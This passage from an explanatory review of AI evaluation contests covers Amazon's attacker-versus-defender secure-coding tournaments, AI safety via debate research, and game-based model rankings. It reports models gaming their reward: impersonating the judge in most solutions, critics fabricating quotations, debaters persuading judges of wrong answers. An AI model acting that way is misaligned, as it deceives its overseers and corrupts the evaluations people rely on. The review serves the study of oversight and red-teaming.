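The organisers conclude that defenders became steadily safer. The average defence success rate only modestly supports this, since it dipped before it rose. But the attackers were also improving and had probing conversations from the second tournament onwards, so the defenders could have improved even if the rate stayed constant. Amazon could have separated the two effects by running the January attackers again in the last tournament.

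An average can also hide a serious weakness. In the third tournament, the second-placed defender had an average success rate of 82.9%, but it lost 65.5% of its conversations with the best attacker, 18% with the next and at most 1% with each of the other three. Someone choosing an assistant might care most about how it performs against the attacker that beats it most often. On that measure, the third-placed defender would have come first, because no attacker beat it in more than 38.5% of conversations.

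Technical failures were also a major reason for that defender's third place. The results list 119 of its conversations as failures, separately from those with unsafe code or help with an attack, and its 75% success rate is correct only if all 119 counted as losses. If Amazon had excluded them, the defender would have scored about 82.1, level with the winner. The third-placed attacker gained most from these failures. It had a 36% success rate against this defender, although only 13 of their 200 conversations (6.5%) had unsafe output. Without the technical failures, it would have dropped to fourth. Some penalty is reasonable because a real assistant that crashes is less useful, but a crash is poor evidence that an attack worked.

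### Why the rankings kept changing

Teams' positions changed a lot from one tournament to the next, especially among the attackers. Amazon gave the teams new anonymous labels each time, so readers can't tell from the published tables which teams rose or fell.

Sahai and colleagues think the cause was the data that teams received between tournaments. Defending teams could train on conversations from the previous tournament. The most successful attacker had supplied the most examples of what to guard against, so its attacks were the most likely to stop working, which reduced its lead. A defender that had done badly had more failures to learn from, which helped it catch up.

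There is indirect evidence that this kind of training works. Goyal and colleagues trained another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on contest conversations in which the defender had behaved safely. On a separate benchmark, the share of its code that was secure rose from 72.6% to 86.0%. On another, its refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 57.1% to 73.9%. The comparison has no utility score, so some of the increase in refusals could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

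Chance probably played a part too. For an attacker that succeeds in 35% of 1,000 conversations, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 1.5 percentage points. The top three attackers in the second tournament were only 4 points apart, so a rerun might have ranked them differently.

Chance can't explain the winning attacker's lead in the third tournament, where it scored 55.9 and the next attacker scored 22.6. The winner succeeded in 58.7% of its conversations, compared with an average of 19% for the other four. Defenders may have learned to resist familiar attacks while the winning team brought something new, or that team may simply have built a much better attacker.

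An attacker's rank depends partly on how recently its methods became known, so a team can drop several places without its system getting any worse. This makes it harder for organisers to tell which attacker is best, but it is useful if they want safer defenders, because attacks that worked become less effective.

The organisers suggest holding smaller tournaments more often, or keeping all the bots online in a continuous contest, and ranking teams by a weighted average of their results over several rounds. Several teams had built their own practice opponents to use between tournaments, which suggests they wanted more frequent feedback. Goyal and colleagues warn that if only the last round counted, teams would have an incentive to hold back their best attacks until then. Averaging would remove that incentive. But an average over several months mixes results against quite different opponents,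 and it would give too little credit to a team that improved late unless recent rounds had more weight.

### People choose the winners

Four attackers and four defenders reached the final in Santa Clara, California, in June 2025. The final began with another automated tournament. Then eight experts, working in pairs, attacked the defenders by hand and tested them on ordinary tasks. They also read a random sample of the attackers' conversations. The experts saw the scores from the automated round, discussed what they had found and chose the winners.

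The experts' tasks correspond closely to the weaknesses of the two multipliers. The experts judged whether an attack was a new idea, which a count of shared words cannot do. They also checked whether defenders were useful beyond the prepared tests, because a defender might have learned to do well only on those tests. Because the experts made up their own attacks, they could find weaknesses that all the attacking bots had missed.

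Human judgement has its own drawbacks. Eight people can examine only a small part of what 16 match-ups produce, and seeing the scores first may have influenced them. Sahai and colleagues do not report the scores from the final, so it is hard to tell whether the experts overturned or confirmed the automated ranking. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* reports that the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the defenders and Purdue University among the attackers. Each winning team received $250,000.

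### What changed in 2026

In the first contest, Amazon was responsible for testing usefulness, but it could not write new tests as quickly as the attacks changed. Sahai and colleagues therefore recommended giving the attacking teams part of this job, and the second contest does so.

In the 2026 edition, defenders extend complete web applications instead of just answering requests for code. Under Amazon's rules, each tournament has two phases. In the build phase, simulated users ask the assistants to add features to an application. The attacking teams supply harmless users, while the defending teams supply malicious ones, who try to get weaknesses into the application. Automated tests check whether the requested features work. In the validation phase, the attackers search the finished applications for weaknesses and try to exploit them.

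According to Amazon's *Call for Proposals*, an attacking team's score now depends on its attacks, the usefulness of the applications its harmless users build with the assistants, and how human-like those users are. In 2025, an assistant's usefulness did not affect the attacking team's score. Now the team loses points if its harmless users make confused or impossible requests, so it has a reason to write realistic ones. An assistant that refuses too much will fail to build what these users ask for, which will lower its own score.

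Defenders are scored on improvements in usefulness as well as security, whereas they earned no credit for beating the original model under the 2025 formula. For the first time, a defending team with a good malicious user can also lower its rivals' scores, because that user tests their assistants.

The validation phase may also produce better evidence of a weakness. CodeGuru only had to recognise a suspicious pattern in the code, but the 2026 rules reward attackers for finding a weakness and exploiting it. A successful exploit shows that the weakness is real, which should reduce false alarms. Amazon scores the results using both automated testing and human evaluation.

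The new rules create a possible conflict of interest, because an attacking team supplies the harmless users and later benefits from weaknesses in the finished applications. It could design a user whose reasonable-sounding requests tend to lead to insecure code. The users must behave like real people, which limits this tactic, but real people also ask for things that are hard to build securely.

*IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Fetzer, 2026) lists ten universities and six further tournament rounds from March to August, with the final in September. Experts again choose the winners. They pose as harmless and malicious users of the assistants, attack the finished applications by hand and assess how good the simulated users are. Amazon planned to announce the winners in October 2026, but no results were readily available in early December.

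## When can debate help a weaker judge reach the right verdict?

Attackers in the Amazon contest won by making another model fail, whereas a debater wins by persuading a judge that its opponent is wrong, which helps the judge if the criticism is true. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using such debates to train models on questions that people can't answer or check alone. Two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because the game is zero-sum (one model's gain is the other's loss), neither gains by letting the other's errors pass.

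### Ten rounds instead of a thousand additions

Suppose a judge has to find the sum of a list of 1,024 numbers. The judge can look up any number and add two numbers, but doesn't have time to add the whole list. Model A's answer is 51,210, and model B's is 51,200.

A must now state a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to 51,210. If A's overall total is wrong, at least one of the half-totals must be wrong too, and B points to a wrong one. A then splits the 512 numbers in that half into two groups of 256 and states a total for each. After ten rounds, a single number is left, and the judge looks it up. If it differs from what A said, B wins. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions, and a list of a million numbers would take only twenty rounds. If A's overall total is right, A can win by giving true totals throughout, because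 B will have no false total to point to.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving method for a harder problem, counting the prime numbers below some enormous number. They expect debates in ordinary language to narrow in a similar way. In their example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point the models still dispute, without hearing anything about beaches or the weather.

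"AI safety via debate" describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and debate needs some evidence that can't be faked. For example, two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

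### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer. A judge working alone is limited to questions it can solve in a practical amount of time. If a model supplies a solution, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, as with a sudoku. With debate, the judge can handle every question that a computer could solve with a practical amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call this class PSPACE, and it includes working out who should win from a given position in Go, if the game has a reasonable limit on its length.

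The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could require unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake in applying its rule. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real models to match it. Their hope for real debates rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test.

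### Errors that neither side can find

B could expose A's false total because B could add up each half. Now suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime. B can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. A divides the possible smaller factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. B knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess. After ten splits, B has only a 1 in 1,024 chance that its chosen range still contains a factor, and hundreds of splits remain. B will almost certainly challenge a true claim and lose.

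The judge could settle this dispute by running the quick test, but many long arguments have no such shortcut, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, which Barnes described in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have B estimate probabilities, so it no longer has to find the error. A, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. B, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them, separately and in combination. A then picks a claim and marks B's probability for it as too high or too low. A gains in proportion to B's error if it picks the right direction and loses if it picks the wrong one. The models repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

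In the prime example, A might divide the possible factors into eight ranges. B can reply that each range has a 1 in 8 chance of containing the factor and that exactly one of them does. Together, these estimates imply that A's number isn't prime. A can't find the factor either, so it can't tell which of the eight estimates is too low, and on average it gains nothing by guessing.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim it makes and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be flawed, the drug would keep its majority. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable, because a 1% doubt about each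 step could mean that one step is always wrong.

The protocol may reject a true but unstable argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a dishonest one. The protection against a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The computation required also rises exponentially with the number of claims in each step, so the prover has to split its argument into a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem with a new definition of stability.

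In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether models can learn to play this game. They trained copies of a model with about 1 billion parameters as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and not merely to the model's small size. Their experiment is too limited to show this, because the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, and the training rewarded it for matching a stronger model's verdicts, unlike the reward in the theory.

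### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. In early experiments, the result depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues let weak judges see all the information on a range of tasks, and the advantage became small or disappeared. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

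The adviser, or consultant, in these comparisons may also be a weak baseline. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the cases, such a judge will be right only 50% of the time. The speaker's group then trained a better-calibrated judge and trained models to debate. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reports that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

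Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison fairer by not forcing any model to defend an answer it considered wrong. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was right. The problems came from programming contests and the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict against ground truth.

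The judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points debate added over a single adviser.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
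| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two changes close to zero could easily be due to chance. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so the wording of the instructions matters too.

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. A critic could point to an input that made a program fail, and the judge could check it. According to Elasky and colleagues, this requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken.

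These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from five pairs, and each pair met either both conditions or neither. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from capability. A single criticism produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

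Such studies also need reliable answer keys. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post about the project, reports that the researchers dropped three other datasets because too many of the recorded answers were wrong.

### People as judges

In two recent studies, debate helped people whose prior beliefs could mislead them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) had people assess claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser.

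*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. People in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

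The group that read debates started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the difference in gains is less impressive than it looks. A person choosing at random would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still poor supervision. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, with more weight for confident people, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate as a group did not improve accuracy.

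The way a debater argues can also sway people's verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or stress an early piece of information. Each of 369 people read one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

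Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The 8.6 points are therefore more informative about a debater that tries several versions of an argument and uses one that works, and they don't describe ordinary debates. Training a model to win could have an effect similar to this selection.

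### AI models as judges

When Carro and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges, the results varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain that drop, and its accuracy fell by a similar amount with a single adviser. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The claim in the paper's title that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments is therefore too broad, but an organiser can't assume that a model judge will benefit from debate because people do.

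In other runs, the researchers told the AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. This is weaker evidence about debate, because a judge that sticks to the false belief may be following its instructions.

The format may partly explain the difference from the study by Elasky and colleagues. Here, one debater always had to defend a false statement, and the stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers. These judges made few errors that debate could correct, and the debater defending the false statement had many chances to talk them out of a right answer.

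### Training the debaters

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, which gives a model many chances to learn what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only for measurement.

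Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions and received more reward when the judge rejected those solutions. Accuracy in this version peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came directly from the right answers. The gain over training without a critic is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak. This stability is the larger benefit because a developer without ground truth wouldn't know when to stop training.

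In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will probably teach them to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick, because it was rewarded for making the solution fail.

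When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Giving the first model a chance to reply made the judge more reliable and improved accuracy. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' study, where extra rounds added nothing but nobody was training the debaters to deceive the judge. All of these results come from math problems with definite answers, and persuasive errors may be harder to catch in a research plan or an essay.

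### Does the better debater win?

Researchers also use debates to rank the debaters, but a scheme that ranks models well may be a bad way to answer questions. Suppose two models debate many questions and take turns defending the correct answer. A judge who always finds the truth will give each model half the wins, so the organiser can't rank them. If the more skilful debater always wins, the ranking is clear, but half of the verdicts are wrong.

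In Auto-Arena, which Ruochen Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, one model writes a question, and two contestants answer it, criticise each other's answers and ask each other follow-up questions over several rounds. Neither contestant is assigned a true or a false side. A committee of model judges then discusses the exchange and decides the winner. The resulting ranking of models agreed closely with human preferences, but this can't show whether the winning answers were true.

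Carro and colleagues' experiments suggest that whether discussion helps such a committee depends on its make-up. In panels of seven copies of one model, discussion slightly lowered accuracy, and judges in the minority often gave in whether they were right or wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges were drawn from several models. Those judges had instructions to hold particular beliefs, so a normal committee might behave differently.

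Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, turn existing exam questions into debates. One model receives the official answer and defends it, while its opponent has to invent and defend a different one. The judge doesn't know which answer is official. After each round from the second onwards, the judge can choose a winner or ask for another round. If there is no winner after five rounds, the defender of the official answer wins. Each pair of models debates every question twice, swapping sides.

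Eleven models, all now outdated, held 5,500 debates on 50 questions. Their debate ranking was similar to their ranking on the ordinary exam, with most models moving by one or two places. Cao and Zhao also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions, which raised its exam score from 50% to 82%. The trained model then won 46% of its debates against the original. That is too close to 50% to show that the training made it worse at debating, but memorising the answers clearly brought no large advantage, which makes sense because one side receives the official answer anyway.

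Verdicts on individual questions could be very inaccurate. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the time, so the judge, GPT-4o, sided with the wrong answer in about 45 of 50 debates. Cao and Zhao present this as evidence that the method separates strong models from weak ones. It does, but the result is also evidence that a strong debater can persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer.

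In another test, seven judges each assessed a full tournament between the same four debaters, and six produced the same ranking. This agreement is only modestly impressive, because the debaters differed greatly in ability and the closest results could have gone either way. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the top two debaters won 167 and 162 of their 300 debates.

With the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, the four debaters won 150, 151, 150 and 149 debates. The judge kept failing to state its verdict in the required format, so the scoring program awarded the debate by default to the defender of the official answer. Nearly all the recorded verdicts must therefore have been correct, but the judge had decided almost none of them, and the tournament couldn't rank the models.

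## How varied must opponents and scenarios be?

In games such as chess and poker, a program can replace the judge. It rejects illegal moves and detects checkmate in chess, or counts the chips in poker, so a contestant can't win by sounding persuasive.

Even an objective result comes from playing particular opponents in a particular setting. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had the same models play chess and two-player poker. The chess figures below are Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. The poker figures are average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet).

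| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 played chess poorly but made money at poker.

The poker winnings also depended on who else was playing. Whatever one model wins, another loses, and GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the net losses among the ten players. Grok 4 finished third, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and big wins in a few match-ups raised its average. Without GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 might well have finished lower.

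### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's competition platform, launched Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models. According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, o3 won all three of its matches 4–0. A knockout is a poor way to rank the whole field, because o3 never played four of the other seven models. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google therefore promised a separate round robin for the official ranking.

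Google added poker and the conversation game Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that it did so because people making real decisions rarely have complete information, as chess players do. In Werewolf, eight models talk and vote to eliminate players, and two of them are secretly werewolves. The rules still determine which team wins, but a model's win rate depends partly on its teammates and its role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore used 31,472 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role.

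By November, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covered 39 models in ten games, with results from 147,015 matches. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a combined rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon means it should win about 59% of their matches. The gap between Argon and Fable 5.2 is too small to say which is stronger.

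Google runs the contest, and its models lead it. The rules leave little room for favouritism in a single match, but Google still chooses the games and how to weight them. All ten games count equally, and half are board games in which both players can see the full state of the game.

A win in these games doesn't always reflect better strategy. In the chess games, models receive no list of legal moves and lose if they make four invalid attempts at the same move. To account for this, *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separately estimates a model's ability to avoid failures, such as timeouts and repeated invalid moves, and its ability to win games that end normally. It draws on about 38,000 matches in 30 games.

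### Models that write the players

In some contests, models write programs that play for them. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) ran tournaments between eight models in six arenas, including tank combat and poker. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, the models edit their code in up to 30 steps without seeing their opponent's code. The programs then compete, and both models receive the records of the games. Every pair played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 25,200 rounds.

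Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall but fourth in poker, where GPT-5 had a large lead. Results were also less stable with more opponents in Core War, where programs fight inside a simulated computer. The winner changed from one round to the next 18.2% of the time with two players and 48.4% with six.

A model can beat the other contestants without being good at the task. Sonnet 4.5 won 69.9% of its tournaments against other models but won no rounds against an expert human's program. These models are now outdated, but any contest without outside opponents only ranks the contestants against each other.

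*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) included outside opponents from the start. Ten models each wrote five bots, programs that play the strategy game StarCraft, with an hour for each bot. Nine human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots joined these 50, for a total of 62 entrants. Every entrant played every other six times, twice on each of three maps, for 366 games per bot and 11,346 in all. McPheeters considers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first place among the models.

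Playing 366 games measures one bot fairly precisely, but the bot is only one attempt by the model that wrote it. A model might write one excellent bot and four weak ones, and more games with the excellent one would never show this. McPheeters therefore averages the ratings of all five bots. If a model's bots are typically rated 100 points above or below its true average, an estimate from one bot would typically be wrong by about 100 points, however many games the bot played. The average of five would typically be wrong by about 45.

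The final score is the model's expected win rate against the 12 bots that the models didn't write, scaled so that the strongest of these bots gets 100 and the weakest gets 0. These are evidently the same 12 bots the models could practise against during their hour. The underlying ratings also include games against unfamiliar bots, but a model could still gain by preparing for the 12 bots used in the final score.

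### Held-out opponents

Held-out opponents are partners or rivals that a contestant could not have trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a set of tests that use them to evaluate agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. Agents that train together can learn to rely on one another's habits. For example, agents that always pass on the left in corridors avoid collisions with each other in training but collide with an unfamiliar agent that passes on the right.

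Melting Pot separates the physical setting, such as the map and the objects, from the other agents in it. Contestants may train in the setting, but they don't encounter the other agents, called the background population, until the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this rule and usually mixes the unfamiliar agents with familiar ones.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They ran the Concordia contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, which handled memory, instructions and so on.

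The contest had five types of scenario:

- friends choose a pub when they have different favourites
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma

In most of the scenarios, an agent could do well for itself only by finding an arrangement that also benefited others. For example, if enough workers strike, they all get higher wages, but each is tempted to keep working and earn that day's pay.

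Each scenario came in two forms. In resident mode, copies of the contestant made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few background agents joined them. In visitor mode, the contestant joined a group of mostly background agents and had to work out how they did things. Some background agents were uncooperative, so a contestant couldn't trust everyone.

Teams had two months to practise on public scenarios. Smith and colleagues then tested the teams' agents in 14 new ones, with different places, times, group sizes and background agents. One language model decided what happened after each action, and another assigned points for the outcome, so Concordia's results, unlike chess results, depend on model judges.

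The agents' average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' simple baseline. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. They had probably tailored the agents to those scenarios, though the new ones may also have been harder.

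The five leading agents and the baseline then played one another. The agent that had ranked first by Elo finished last, and the one that had ranked fourth won. Only 24 points had separated these two, so a change in their order isn't surprising. The former leader's fall below the baseline, which had ranked 16th, is a much bigger change, although three other ranking methods put that agent fourth of the six. The contest is useful evidence that co-players affect a ranking, but it provides little evidence of how well today's much stronger models cooperate.

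### Fixed or fresh scenarios

An organiser can check fixed scenarios for errors and give every contestant the same ones. New scenarios are harder for contestants to prepare for, but one contestant may get an easier set than another. In Game Arena's poker, the cards are new, but the models play each deal twice and swap seats and cards the second time, so neither benefits from a better hand.

New scenarios can also be less varied than they look. Concordia's test changed the details of five familiar dilemmas, but even a hundred haggling scenes would not test whether an agent can organise a strike. In Game Arena's chess, the models consistently opened with the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added a version that starts each game from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking stayed much the same, which is good evidence that it didn't depend on the Sicilian, but also means that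 the extra variety added little information about which models were stronger.

An organiser therefore needs a better measure of coverage than the number of scenarios. Plomecka and colleagues had 15 AI researchers rate how much each game demands six abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and language. If no game demands an ability strongly, the contest has a gap in its coverage. But these ratings record what people think a game requires, and a model may win in some other way. Before their contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the abilities it required, and afterwards they checked whether the labels helped to predict the scores. The labels helped for most agents, which makes them more credible.

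The results can also show whether the games are varied enough. If two games always rank the models in the same order, the second adds little. In an earlier Game Arena release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal combined ratings. Opus 5 was stronger in most of the board games, but Sol won their poker matches 118 to 82, a difference that a contest without poker would not have shown.

Where contestants choose the tests themselves, the scoring can encourage variety, as LivingArena's reduced payoffs and Amazon's diversity score do.

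### How many matches?

If a contestant wins 60% of *n* games against an opponent, the usual 95% margin of error on that win rate is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*).

| Games | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.5 points | 42.5% to 77.5% |
| 300 | ±5.5 points | 54.5% to 65.5% |

The contestant could still be the weaker player after 30 games, but after 300 it is very likely the stronger one. Ten times as many games reduce the margin of error only by a factor of about three, and reducing it to one percentage point would take about 9,200 games.

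The formula assumes that the games are independent and that neither side has a built-in advantage. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden pieces, the player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games. A model that always moved first could win 60% without being any better than its opponent, which is why organisers have the players swap sides. If many of the games are nearly identical, they provide less information than the formula implies.

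Ranking closely matched models takes far more games than ranking mismatched ones, so Plomecka and colleagues used a program to decide how many games each pair should play. Most pairs started with an allowance of 40 games, which the program reduced once the order of the two models was more than 95% certain. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. In the eight two-player games, this avoided 61.9% of the matches. When they replayed the method on a complete chess tournament, it produced almost the same ranking from 1,462 of the 6,120 games. They haven't made this comparison with real matches in the other games.

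Even after 40 games, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The combined ratings are more precise because they use results against many opponents, and Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on 3,739 matches.

Measuring performance precisely in one game can also use up the budget for others. The ten games cost $1.44 million to run, and poker took 72.5% of that because each match has 100 hands. More repetitions can't make up for missing scenarios. Another thousand chess games would improve the estimate of a model's chess strength but wouldn't test whether it can bluff.

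### Variety against comparability over time

New games and opponents keep a contest informative, but they also change what a rating means. When 16 models joined Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues kept the old results of 15 models whose setup hadn't changed and used their average rating to fix the scale. They retested eight others with updated software. GPT-5.5's rating still fell from 310.6 to 283.6 between the two releases. The model is unlikely to have got worse, because Game Arena tests fixed versions. Its new opponents, the updated software or the adjusted scale could explain the fall.

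Permanent reference opponents, such as StarSkirmish's human-written bots, make scores easier to compare over time but give developers a fixed target. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) describes training a model specifically for such coding arenas, and StarSkirmish already offers help to developers who want to train models on its game. An organiser can keep a few reference opponents and regularly replace the rest with held-out ones. If a contestant then improves against the familiar opponents but not the new ones, it has probably learned to beat the familiar ones in particular.

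## How are results turned into scores and rankings?

Amazon averaged each system's success rates and multiplied them by utility or diversity, but most contests between AI systems use ratings, which account for the strength of each opponent. A plain win rate is fair only if everyone faces similar opponents, because a model that wins 60% of its games against strong opponents may be better than one that wins 80% against weak ones.

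### Elo: one match at a time

The best-known rating system comes from chess. A's expected score against B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A has a rating of 1688 and B has 1656, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.08)) = 0.546. With no draws, A should win about 54.6% of its matches against B.

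After each match, both ratings change:

New rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K determines how much one result changes a rating, and its traditional values are 16 and 32. With K at 32, A gains 14.5 points for a win and loses 17.5 for a defeat, because A was slightly more likely to win. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. A single defeat would put A behind B, with 1670.5 points to B's 1673.5.

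The order of the matches also affects the ratings. Suppose two models start on 1500 points and play each other twice, winning one match each. After the first match, the winner has 1516 points and the loser has 1484. The loser then wins the second match and gains 17.5 points rather than 16, because it had the lower rating. It finishes 3 points ahead, even though the two models have identical records.

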